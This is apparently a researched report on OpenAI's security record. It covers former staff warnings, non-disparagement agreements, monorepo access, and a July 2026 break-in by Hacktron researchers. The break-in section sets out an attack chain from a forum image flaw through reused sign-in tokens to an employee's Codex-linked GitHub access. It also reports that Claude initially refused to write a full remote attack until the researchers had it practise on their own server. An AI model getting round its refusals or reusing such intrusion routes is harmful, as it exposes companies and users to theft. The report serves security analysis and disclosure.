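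The memo can't support the claim that staff gave warnings before ChatGPT's launch, because Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI months after the launch. It may also not be independent evidence, since Aschenbrenner could be one of Reuters' five sources, or the five could have had his memo in mind when they described approaches to the board. In either case, the 2023 warning and part of the 2026 report would describe the same event.

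His account also suggests that OpenAI's leaders didn't simply ignore warnings. Some managers called the memo helpful, and directors, if he understood correctly, pressed management about it. In his telling, executives resented the directors' questions.

HR's formal warning would be the most useful document to see. If the stated offence is sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner is right about the most serious part of his story, whatever the reason for his dismissal. If it is only how he wrote about China, OpenAI's version becomes much easier to believe.

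## Former staff testimony in 2024 and tighter access in 2025

William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI as a researcher for three years, testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he wrote that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass its access controls and take its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This accusation, which he made under his own name, was more serious than any in the 2026 Reuters report.

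### How the claim differs from the 2026 report

Reuters' sources described code and research documents that staff had permission to read. Saunders described access controls on the models themselves that hundreds of engineers could bypass. Giving fewer people permission would achieve little unless the controls were also better enforced, and vice versa.

Storing the weights separately from the main code, as OpenAI says it does, doesn't resolve Saunders's concern, because separate storage is only as safe as the controls around it.

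He gave no dates, but he resigned in February 2024, so his three years began in about early 2021. GPT-4 finished its main training in 2022, so at least one vulnerable period fell between then and his departure. Others could date from before ChatGPT's launch, when Reuters' sources say the first warnings began. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so "hundreds" of engineers would have been a large part of the company.

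Saunders spoke under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. He presumably knew what he could access with his own account, and could infer the rest from who had similar access. But he worked on alignment, not security, and a thief who got past the access controls would still have had to move terabytes of data out unnoticed. Saunders may not have known about monitoring that would have caught this. His statement doesn't describe the vulnerabilities or allege that anyone used them. Leaving out the details was responsible if any of the vulnerabilities were still open, but outsiders can't check the claim without them. He was also asking Congress for new rules, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

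Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether AI companies reward staff for safety work or for getting to market first. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Saunders replied that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that it was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. This supports what Reuters' sources said about management's priorities, and it makes the motive sound fairly ordinary. Executives could have turned down a control because researchers would find it annoying, without ever weighing security against Google's next release.

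Jan Leike, who had managed Saunders and co-led the superalignment team, had made a related complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models, and listed security and confidentiality among the neglected subjects. Because his post was about readiness for future models, it doesn't confirm that anyone could have stolen GPT-4.

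Another witness, Helen Toner, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and might have known whether security warnings reached the directors. Blumenthal asked her to explain her written remark about the fragility of internal guardrails. Her examples were about safety reviews. In one, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. She also told the senators that she had confidentiality obligations, so little can be inferred from what she left out.

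### What could keep staff quiet

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had given every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement. Vox had revealed the terms in May 2024. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Vox thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

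A former engineer who said publicly that hundreds of colleagues could have stolen GPT-4 would surely have been criticising the company. Because the agreement was itself secret, the public couldn't tell whether former employees who stayed silent were content or afraid to speak. The shortage of public complaints before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that staff thought security was fine.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it, according to the posts quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed leaked documents with such terms, though his signature doesn't prove that he read the clause. In an April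 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Even if Altman didn't know about the provision and OpenAI never enforced it, it could still deter people from speaking, since they couldn't be sure that OpenAI wouldn't enforce it later.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By August the company no longer mentioned this exception. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in a Washington Post article, also published by the Press Herald (2024), that OpenAI had voided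 the provisions for "all current and former employees".

Current and former staff of leading AI companies, including Saunders, published an open letter on 4 June 2024 called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by holding back money they have earned;
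- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity. Toner made the same point at the hearing, saying that a would-be whistleblower has to guess whether an existing law covers the problem. A company with lax security for its models, for example, may not be breaking any law.

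Security warnings are also hard to make in public because the best proof of a vulnerability is a description of it, which is confidential and would help a thief. An anonymous route to somebody competent outside management would therefore be more useful to a worried engineer than permission to speak publicly. OpenAI's May 2024 release allowed staff to criticize the company, but they still had to keep its secrets. A rule of this kind led to the three dismissals of October 2026.

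In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five senators asked Altman, "Have OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity practices?" (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied on 31 July but did not answer that question, even though Bourgeois had acknowledged earlier that month that Aschenbrenner had raised concerns.

The senators also asked OpenAI to promise not to exclude critics from tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel anyone's equity, but did not promise that critics could take part in the sales. Critics who were unable to sell would keep their shares but could not easily use them to pay a lawyer.

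Separately, unnamed whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, then asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). Bourgeois said that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to any government agency.

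### What the board changed in 2024

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after the Vox report and before Saunders testified in September. OpenAI linked the committee to the start of training on its next frontier model. The committee's technical members included Matt Knight, the head of security, and the company said it would consult former cybersecurity officials such as Rob Joyce.

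Paul Nakasone, the former director of the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee in June. The New York Times had not yet revealed the 2023 theft of internal messages, so OpenAI wasn't responding to that publicity, although its board had heard about the theft the year before. Someone who has run an intelligence agency knows how states steal secrets and can tell when an executive's assurances are weak. That would help with the complaint that warnings to the board had no effect. It would be less help to an engineer who wants a particular vulnerability fixed, because directors don't set access permissions.

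The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's processes. OpenAI published the results in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) on 16 September, the day before Saunders testified. The company said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation" and more staff for its round-the-clock security teams. Segmentation applies least privilege to a whole company by dividing up information so that access to one part doesn't bring access to the rest. OpenAI presented these plans as further progress by a company that already led the field. The segmentation plan also lends some support to the employees who said that too many people could see too much, because a company doesn't usually expand its segmentation if it thinks the existing divisions are good enough.

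The doubt about whether the committee oversees everyday security dates from these months. In May its remit covered decisions about OpenAI's "projects and operations", which clearly include everyday security. By September OpenAI described the remit more narrowly, as covering measures "related to model development and deployment".

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

On 26 March 2025, OpenAI raised the top award in its bug bounty, the programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, from $20,000 to $100,000. It reserved the new maximum for exceptional critical findings, and raised it again in November 2026. A larger prize attracts more skilled people, whose reports would help address the worry that outsiders could break in easily. A bounty is much less useful against excessive access inside the company, because outsiders can't normally see that hundreds of employees can open the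 same folder.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had hired the security company SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. This measure is more directly relevant to what Saunders described, because testers who start with an ordinary employee's account could find the kind of hole that would let an engineer reach the weights. OpenAI did not say whether the testers start with such an account, and it published no results.

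### The restrictions reported in July 2025

The Financial Times reported on 8 July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more thoroughly. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific breach and was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

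OpenAI restricted o1 to cleared staff, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder. OpenAI announced o1 a few days before Saunders testified, so it must have been using information tenting for at least one project by 2024.

OpenAI also kept some of its technology on isolated computers, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Requiring approval for each internet connection is safer than blocking only those that look suspicious. Futurism adds that OpenAI installed fingerprint checks around its offices and strengthened physical security at its data centres.

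| Restriction | Older complaint it would help with | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects closed to all but named staff | Employees could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work | Holes that let people get past the list, and theft by someone who is on it |
| Isolated systems, with internet connections blocked unless approved | Hundreds of engineers could have taken the models | Methods that a person can remember, photograph or discuss, and documents kept on services that need the internet, such as Slack |
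| Fingerprint checks | Outsiders could get at secrets easily, for example with a borrowed badge | An employee who is entitled to be in the building |
| Closer vetting of staff | Aschenbrenner's fear of a foreign agent on the payroll | An employee whom somebody recruits or threatens after the check |

The restrictions address these complaints more directly than they address the event that reportedly sped them up. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers, so a company can do this without help from an OpenAI employee or access to OpenAI's offices or internal network. To prevent it, OpenAI would have to watch for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, or limit what its models reveal. Still, the suspected copying may have persuaded executives that the company's other secrets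 needed more protection.

If so, competition led OpenAI to tighten security in 2025, whereas Reuters' sources said that it had distracted management from security. Both accounts can be true. Tenting slows research, so the executives who adopted it gave up some of the speed that Saunders said they prized. They seem to have done so once they thought that theft could also make OpenAI fall behind its competitors.

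How well a tent works depends on where its members keep their files. If the code for a tented project was in the shared repository that AsiaOne described, colleagues outside the tent could read it even though they could not ask about the project. Keeping the code in one of OpenAI's restricted repositories would prevent this.

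## Who could read OpenAI's source code and research documents

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, a shared store of program files and their change history. The five people who spoke to Reuters said that anyone at the company with access to the code could therefore see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. In the answers that AsiaOne carried, OpenAI described what the repository does and does not contain, but did not deny that employees could read code from different projects in it.

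### Why companies put their code in one place

Programmers call a single repository for many projects a monorepo. Suppose ten products share the same password-checking code. If each product has its own repository, an engineer who fixes a flaw in that code has to get ten teams to adopt the new version, and some of them will be late. In a monorepo, the engineer can change the shared code and everything that depends on it in one step, then run all ten products' tests before anyone uses the result. Google has kept most of its code in a monorepo for many years, so OpenAI's choice had precedent.

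Wide reading access also has some security benefits. In a guide to how its staff use Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI quotes a performance engineer who, when fixing a bug, asks Codex where else in the codebase the same problem might appear. The guide also suggests asking Codex to find every module that builds database queries by hand, which can let attackers insert their own commands. An engineer who can see only one project can't do either search properly, so a company that divides its code to make theft harder may take longer to find its own vulnerabilities.

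Unlike separate repositories, a monorepo does not isolate projects from one another, a drawback that Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told Plumb that a monorepo can become a "monolithic target" when one account has broad access to it.

### Permission to read and permission to change

OpenAI's monorepo is on GitHub, a code-hosting service. GitHub's permissions give read access to a whole repository and can't block individual folders, so an engineer who needs one folder to maintain ChatGPT's billing page can read all the others too.

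This follows from how Git, the software underneath GitHub, works. Git saves each version as a snapshot of the entire repository, and by default a user who downloads the repository gets every file and the full history. Earlier versions still contain a confidential design note after someone deletes it, and closing an engineer's account doesn't remove any copy on the engineer's laptop.

GitHub's finer controls apply to changes. An engineer who wants to alter code opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main version. The company can require approval from whoever owns the affected folder and require the code to pass automatic tests first. Under these rules, the billing engineer could read the training code but couldn't alter it unless the training team agreed. The rules protect well against sabotage, but they don't stop someone with read access from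 stealing the code.

Some standard advice about coding agents has the same limitation. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that an agent that only needs to read code shouldn't have permission to change it. He's right, but a read-only agent in a monorepo can still read everything. GitHub also lets a company confine an automated program to selected repositories and give it a credential that expires after an hour. But this doesn't protect secrets in the repositories the program can read, and an hour may be enough time to copy them.

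Avakian said that if two pieces of code need different levels of trust, keeping them in the same monorepo may create unnecessary risk. Google avoids this problem because the repository software it wrote for itself can restrict access to individual files. A company that uses GitHub has to move the sensitive code to a separate repository.

### What OpenAI says about the code

OpenAI says it has done this, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. This doesn't contradict the sources, because a monorepo could hold 95% of a company's code while the 5% that competitors most want is elsewhere. But OpenAI's claim doesn't cover all of its most sensitive work, and the employees complained about sensitive projects they could see.

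The answer also describes only the current setup. OpenAI didn't say when it moved the code or, if the code was always in the separate repositories, when it set them up. If it made the change in 2024, for example, the people who complained in 2022 were right at the time.

OpenAI's statement that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code is easy to believe. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project with its own repository, which reached about a million lines in five months while three engineers directed Codex. That project began with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it isn't evidence about earlier years. A separate repository also isn't necessarily restricted.

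The company also says that the model weights are not in the monorepo. This too is in the present tense, but it was probably true in 2022 as well, because code repositories handle very large files poorly. GitHub blocks ordinary files over 100 megabytes, and a leading model's weights are thousands of times larger.

OpenAI says the "critical details" of its models are not in the monorepo, but it is unclear what those details include besides the weights. If they include its training methods, a curious employee would mostly have found product and infrastructure code, and the allegation is much less serious than it sounds. If OpenAI meant only the weights and similar material, its algorithmic secrets could still be in the monorepo. Reuters was paraphrasing OpenAI, so the exact words are weak evidence of what the company meant.

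Ordinary accounts could still reach the monorepo after OpenAI separated its most sensitive code. In July 2026, outside researchers reached the monorepo through one employee's Codex account.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 employees, each working on one of 50 projects, with 20 people per project. Each year, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking over any given account, independently of the others. A project is exposed if the attacker takes over at least one account that can read it.

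If *n* accounts can read a project, the chance that all of them stay safe for the year is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that the project is exposed is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Accounts that can read each project | Chance that a given project is exposed within a year | Average number of projects exposed, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (its own team) | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| 300 | 26% | 13 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 63% | 32 |

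In every row, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one account at the company. Restricting access limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't make one less likely. A stolen account exposes one project if each project is open only to its own team, and all 50 if everyone can read everything.

The middle rows suggest that a company can get most of the benefit without restricting access very tightly. If 100 people can read each project, enough to include neighbouring teams and a few managers, the risk to any one project is less than a sixth of that in the open company. The risk also grows with time, reaching 98% with open access and 8% with closed teams over four years, roughly the period between the first warnings and the Reuters report.

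Real companies differ from this one in several ways, and some of the differences make restriction less useful than the table implies:

- Attackers often get many accounts at once, for example through a flaw in a sign-in system. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 accounts fall together or none do. The yearly risk to a project is then 0.1% whether 20 people can read it or 1,000.
- An attacker who wants a particular project will concentrate on its 20 members, so their accounts are at more risk than the average.
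- Some accounts have to read everything. If ten administrators can open every project, 30 accounts can expose each one, and the 2% becomes 3%. Automated programs with their own accounts add to this.

Other omissions, by contrast, make the calculation understate the risk of an open repository. It covers stolen accounts but not employees who decide to steal, and 1,000 people could steal from an open repository, compared with 20 for a closed project. With an open repository, an attacker can also target the most careless person in the whole company.

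A stolen account doesn't always lead to a theft, because the security team may shut it down before the attacker copies anything. The example also doesn't count the work that restrictions slow down, so it can't show how many readers a project should have. The 0.1% risk per account is a guess. At a tenth of that risk, the figures would be about 10% for the open company and 0.2% for closed teams.

### When disorder was a defence

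The monorepo was dense and complicated, and Reuters wrote that this may have put off some attackers in the past. Intruders in a large, unfamiliar codebase don't know which folders matter, what the project names mean or which of several similar programs is in use, and they can't search for terms they don't know. The longer they spend looking around, the more likely somebody is to notice.

The messy code was never much of a defence against a determined thief, who could copy the whole repository and study it later. A government could assign a team to study it. Employees who already knew their way around the code had no such difficulty. Nobody has identified an attacker who got in and gave up because the code was a mess, so Reuters was right to say only that the mess "may" have helped.

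Coding agents remove most of what protection there was. OpenAI's own guide describes engineers using Codex in parts of the codebase they don't know, to find the core logic of a feature, trace how data moves through a system and map how services relate. Codex also turns up missing documentation that would take people a lot of effort to write by hand. OpenAI recommends asking it where the code that checks users' identities is, and the answer would also be useful to an intruder. The company wrote the guide while Codex was still a research preview, and later agents are considerably better.

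The change also affects old thefts. If somebody copied part of the repository in 2022 but couldn't understand it, they could give the same files to an agent today.

Agents may also make thieves harder to spot. A few years ago, an account that opened files from 40 projects in an hour would have looked odd. By December 2025, more than 92% of OpenAI's technical staff were using Codex, according to a talk that OpenAI summarised on its forum. An agent working for an honest engineer may well read that widely. The security team can still look for unusual patterns, but the volume of reading alone is probably a weaker sign of theft than it was.

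OpenAI now has more reason to keep its code together, because an agent is more useful when it can follow a connection from one project into the next. According to the forum summary, engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests. Some of that gap could exist because productive engineers adopted Codex first, but even an increase half that size would make executives reluctant to hide code from the agents.

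Avakian advises security chiefs to start with the credential an agent uses, list everything it can reach, and give agents their own identities where possible. An agent with its own identity can have narrower access than the employee who gives it work, but in a monorepo its access still can't be narrower than the whole repository.

### Research documents on GitHub and Slack

The five sources also said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and that some employees feared a motivated person could find crucial information there. Anyone with access to a GitHub repository can read both its code and the notes stored with it.

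In Slack, by contrast, ordinary members of a company's workspace can search and open any public channel, while a private channel is open only to its members. A researcher who wants comments on a plan has a reason to post it in a public channel, where more people will see it. After several years of such posts, the company has an unplanned, searchable archive of its research. In the 2023 theft that The Star described, the stolen technical details came from staff discussions, so access to the code wasn't needed.

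AI tools have also made these documents easier to find. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) introduced an internal program that answers employees' questions about company data. The program draws on Slack, Google Docs and the note-taking service Notion, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that many people at the company also connect their own ChatGPT to Slack.

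Xu and her colleagues say they built the agent around OpenAI's permissions. If those permissions work, the agent can't show employees anything they weren't already allowed to open. But it can find documents that they were allowed to open and would never have come across. Permissions that were harmless when nobody knew where to look may no longer be harmless. (A court filing says that the engineer arrested in October 2026 used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.)

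OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work. This is the best supported of the company's answers, because one of the five sources, a critic, agrees. OpenAI also more or less concedes the complaint about the past, since access must have been wider before it was restricted. Neither OpenAI nor the source said when this happened or whether it covered old material. Even if a new project's channel is closed, plans that people posted in public channels three years earlier stay readable there unless somebody moves them.

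### Changes to the tools for testing models

Three of the sources also complained about the internal tools OpenAI uses to test its models. According to Radar Digital's summary, researchers' changes to these tools did not always go through regular security reviews.

A testing tool typically gives a model a set of tasks, runs any code the model writes and records the score. It needs access to the model, which may be months from release, and often to other systems. A researcher who wants to test whether a model can use a new software library might change the tool so that the model can download the library from the internet. The tool then has an outside connection that it didn't have before, and the researcher, who was thinking about the test, may not have considered who else could use that connection.

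Ordinary code review can miss this, because the reviewer mainly checks whether the change does what its author intended, while a security reviewer asks what an attacker could reach by taking control of the tool. By the end of 2025, according to the forum summary, Codex automatically reviewed every internal pull request at OpenAI, which would catch some security mistakes. But the summary describes these reviews as a way of finding bugs, and they would miss any script that a researcher runs without opening a pull request.

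OpenAI reviews the security of some internal tools. In StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*, an engineering manager describes how his team handles software for recruitment and human resources. When a tool that a few people built for themselves is about to spread to the whole company, it has to "graduate", and the team checks that it follows least privilege and works out how much damage an attacker could do through it.

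One such tool helps engineers draft performance reviews and needed to connect to the system where OpenAI manages them. The staff website that hosts the tool is reachable from the public internet so that new recruits can use it. Vassallo's team therefore built a service between the website and the review system, so that someone who broke into the website would not get direct access to the performance records.

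This is sensible practice, but it doesn't answer the three sources, who were talking about research tools. Vassallo describes a trigger based on the number of users. That suits a tool for drafting performance reviews, where the risk grows as more people rely on it, but a testing tool with only four users might still have access to an unreleased model. If OpenAI's researchers followed a similar rule, their tools could have stayed below the threshold for years, though there is no public account of what rule they followed.

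EconoTimes reports OpenAI's response that its internal tools now get regular reviews, which doesn't refute the claim about the past. The company hasn't said when the reviews became regular, who carries them out, or whether a researcher has to wait for one before using a modified tool.

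## How outside researchers reached OpenAI's code in July 2026

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's monorepo through one employee's account. They started with a flaw in OpenAI's public help forum, used a mistake in its sign-in system to take over the account, and reached the code through Codex, which the employee had connected to the monorepo. They opened one harmless change request to prove they had access, then stopped. The firm's own account is *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, the online names of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. By their count, they reached the repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they reported the problem.

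### From a help forum to the monorepo

The forum runs on Discourse, online discussion software, and the company behind Discourse hosts it. The forum processed users' uploaded images with a component that had a flaw. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, the component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the fix had not reached the forum. The team later found the same component in software from Meta, Slack and GitHub, so the forum flaw is weak evidence of carelessness at OpenAI in particular.

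OpenAI made the sign-in mistake. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Logging in produces a token, a string of characters that proves a user's identity so they don't have to keep typing a password. The forum's tokens also worked on ChatGPT, according to 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Under least privilege, a forum token would have worked only on the forum.

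As a result, any customer or employee who had logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Plumb adds that the victim didn't have to do anything further. Training staff to spot spear phishing would therefore not have protected them.

The researchers, rootxharsh and colleagues, took over several employees' accounts and reached the code through one account's GitHub connection. GitHub grants read access to a whole repository at a time, so that connection covered the entire monorepo. They point out that people also connect Slack and email to ChatGPT, so an attacker could in theory have searched staff conversations too, though they didn't try this themselves.

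The security company BeyondTrust had already reported in March 2026 that a flaw in Codex could expose the credentials it uses for GitHub. In its report, quoted by SecurityWeek, the company described coding agents as "live execution environments with access to sensitive credentials". OpenAI fixed that flaw. Hacktron found a different one, but both were dangerous because an agent connected to a company's code is as sensitive as the code.

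### Whether the researchers read any code

The change request proposed an edit to a documentation file, and OpenAI did not accept it. GitHub numbered it 1,186,742. GitHub numbers change requests and bug reports in a single sequence, so people and programs at OpenAI had already opened more than a million of them in this repository.

The researchers say they chose this kind of proof to avoid learning anything sensitive, and Plumb reports that they stopped before reading source code. According to 中新经纬, however, OpenAI's review of its GitHub records found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (information about files, such as their names and dates). 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026) describes limited reads of metadata and code.

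Both sides could be telling the truth. Codex has to read a file before it can propose an edit, and it normally starts a task by copying the repository onto a temporary machine. OpenAI's records could therefore show an account reading code that none of the three researchers looked at, though a thief with the same access would have had no reason not to look.

### The report and the fix

Hacktron's timeline uses universal time. In San Francisco, the main events fell over a Friday night and the following Saturday.

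| San Francisco time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 24 July, 10–11 pm | The team takes control of the forum |
| Saturday 25 July, 1–3 am | It reports the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty |
| Saturday, 6:30–8:30 am | It takes over an employee's account, opens the change request and stops |
| Saturday, 3:49 pm | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

Fourteen hours is fast for a report that arrived in the middle of a weekend night. OpenAI narrowed what the forum's tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, according to 第一财经. Once a forum token worked only on the forum, breaking into the forum no longer led to the code. OpenAI therefore did not have to wait for Discourse, which by Hacktron's timeline had its own fix ready on 27 July. (Discourse told the Journal that it fixed the problem on the 25th, perhaps meaning only the forums it hosts itself.)

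The team had already filed its report when it took over the employee's account. The argument for going on is that a company can easily underrate a flaw that nobody has shown to be serious, but would find it hard to dismiss a change request in its own repository. The argument against is that OpenAI already had the report, and the employee had not agreed to let strangers use the account. The team added the new evidence to its report and messaged friends at OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw about seven hours later, so the timeline doesn't show whether it would have acted as quickly on the original report alone.

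### The $6,500 award

On 1 September OpenAI paid the team $6,500; its top award at the time was $100,000. In a comment on the payment, OpenAI said that its rules explicitly excluded testing the forum and that the money "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". 第一财经 called the whole exercise authorised security testing, but by OpenAI's account the first step, testing the forum, was not authorised.

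OpenAI had a good reason for the exclusion, since it can't really invite people to attack servers that another company runs. But hostile attackers ignore such rules, so the exclusion mostly deterred people who would have reported what they found. Researchers who obeyed it might also have missed a serious mistake in OpenAI's own sign-in system, which the team demonstrated by first breaking into the forum.

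It is hard to say whether $6,500 was fair, because OpenAI has not publicly described the sign-in flaw, according to The Hacker News. It does look low for a flaw that led to the company's main code repository. A criminal or a foreign government would presumably have paid much more. (OpenAI later gave Hacktron a contract.)

### What the AI models contributed

The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, starting with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to vetted security professionals. The model found that the image component of the forum software, Discourse, lacked certain security fixes. It then helped write an attack that worked on the team's own copy of Discourse but failed against OpenAI's forum, which had an extra layer of protection.

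Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 while the team was still working. According to Plumb, Claude at first refused to write a full attack on a remote server, so the researchers had it practise on their own forum. It succeeded after four hours, and the researchers then got into OpenAI's forum.

The researchers broke into the accounts and software around the model behind ChatGPT, but did not attack the model itself. Some coverage, such as CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, misleadingly connected the case to worries about attacks on large language models. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that people chose the target and found the weak point, and that the sign-in mistake mattered more than the attack Claude wrote. An intruder who got into the forum another way would have found the same tokens.

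Trent is right about why the damage could have been so large. But the sign-in mistake was useful only to someone who controlled the forum. The team failed to gain that control with the older model, then succeeded within hours with the new one. This is about as close to a before-and-after comparison as one can get from a real break-in, though by then the researchers had also had more time and knew the problem better.

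第一财经 stresses that Hacktron was a team of three with subscriptions to Claude and Codex, and that AI took over much of the work that used to need senior specialists. That may make the team sound more ordinary than it was, since its members had studied Discourse before and guessed correctly that the forum would lead further into OpenAI. A beginner with the same subscriptions would probably not have known where to start. But Claude seems to have saved these skilled researchers a good deal of time, and foreign intelligence services employ many people with such skills.

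### What the break-in proves

The case proves that an outsider who had taken over one employee's account could reach the repository OpenAI's engineers share. It also supports the employees' claim that outsiders could get sensitive information with relative ease, at least for July 2026. Hacktron's timeline doesn't record OpenAI noticing the intrusion on its own, although OpenAI may have seen signs that the team never heard about.

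People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". That makes the access considerably more serious, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement to Reuters in November that the critical details of its models are elsewhere. OpenAI could have moved material out after the break-in, or it could use "critical details" more narrowly than the Journal's sources would. Although those sources were unnamed, they did not describe the worst possible case, since they also said that the repository should not contain the model weights.

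So the case does not show that anyone could have copied a model. It also does not show that an intruder could have altered OpenAI's products, because proposing a change is much easier than getting it accepted.

The incident also does not straightforwardly support closing off parts of the code. The sign-in flaw exposed every employee who had logged in to the forum. If enough of them had, an attacker could have looked for someone working on the project of most interest, and tighter read permissions would only have made the search longer. Limiting what a forum token could do was the better defence.

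There is no public evidence that a hostile party used the same route. But OpenAI has not said how long the sign-in mistake existed, so outsiders can't tell how long an attacker could have exploited it.

Malware had already reached some of OpenAI's code by another route. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that attackers had hidden malware in TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, and that it had infected two employees' devices. According to The Hacker News, the company found unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories that those two employees could open. The malware searched for credentials and stole a small number. OpenAI said that no other information or code was affected, but did not say whether the monorepo was among the repositories accessed.

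The attackers in that episode meant harm, so it is better evidence of a real threat than Hacktron's. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's secrets, because the company says the attackers took only credentials.

### Researchers who say OpenAI disregarded them

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that independent security researchers had found bugs in recent months that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. They had also found flaws that would have let them see the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded them when they contacted the company.

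The flaw that exposed code sounds similar to Hacktron's. But rootxharsh and colleagues publicly thanked OpenAI for its attention to detail and fast resolution, so the complaint about being disregarded probably came from somebody else. The bugs in staff communications may be the most important of these findings. The researchers say they could view the messages, but they say only that they would have been able to see the code and chat logs. The hacker in 2023 also took staff messages, and OpenAI said afterward that it had fixed the flaw responsible. There is no sign that the same flaw was involved in 2026, but the same kind of information was exposed again.

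OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes every report seriously. Even if that is its policy, it could still fail in particular cases, because a bug bounty depends on triage, the sorting of reports by urgency. The people who do triage see many mistaken or exaggerated reports and will sometimes reject a valid one.

Something like this seems to have happened to Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher who reported that ChatGPT had exposed other people's data to him. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026), he alleges a "triage failure". OpenAI's bounty programme reopened his reports, accepted them at the highest priority and paid him $2,000, and it now lists the problem as fixed. Since the reports had to be reopened, at least one reviewer had apparently set aside a finding that the programme later rated as critical. There is no indication that Uzonyi was among the researchers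 who spoke to the Times.

His title also mentions a "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem", which may explain the mistake. ChatGPT sometimes invents convincing personal details, so a reviewer who sees what looks like a stranger's medical record may assume the model made it up, even if it belongs to a real person.

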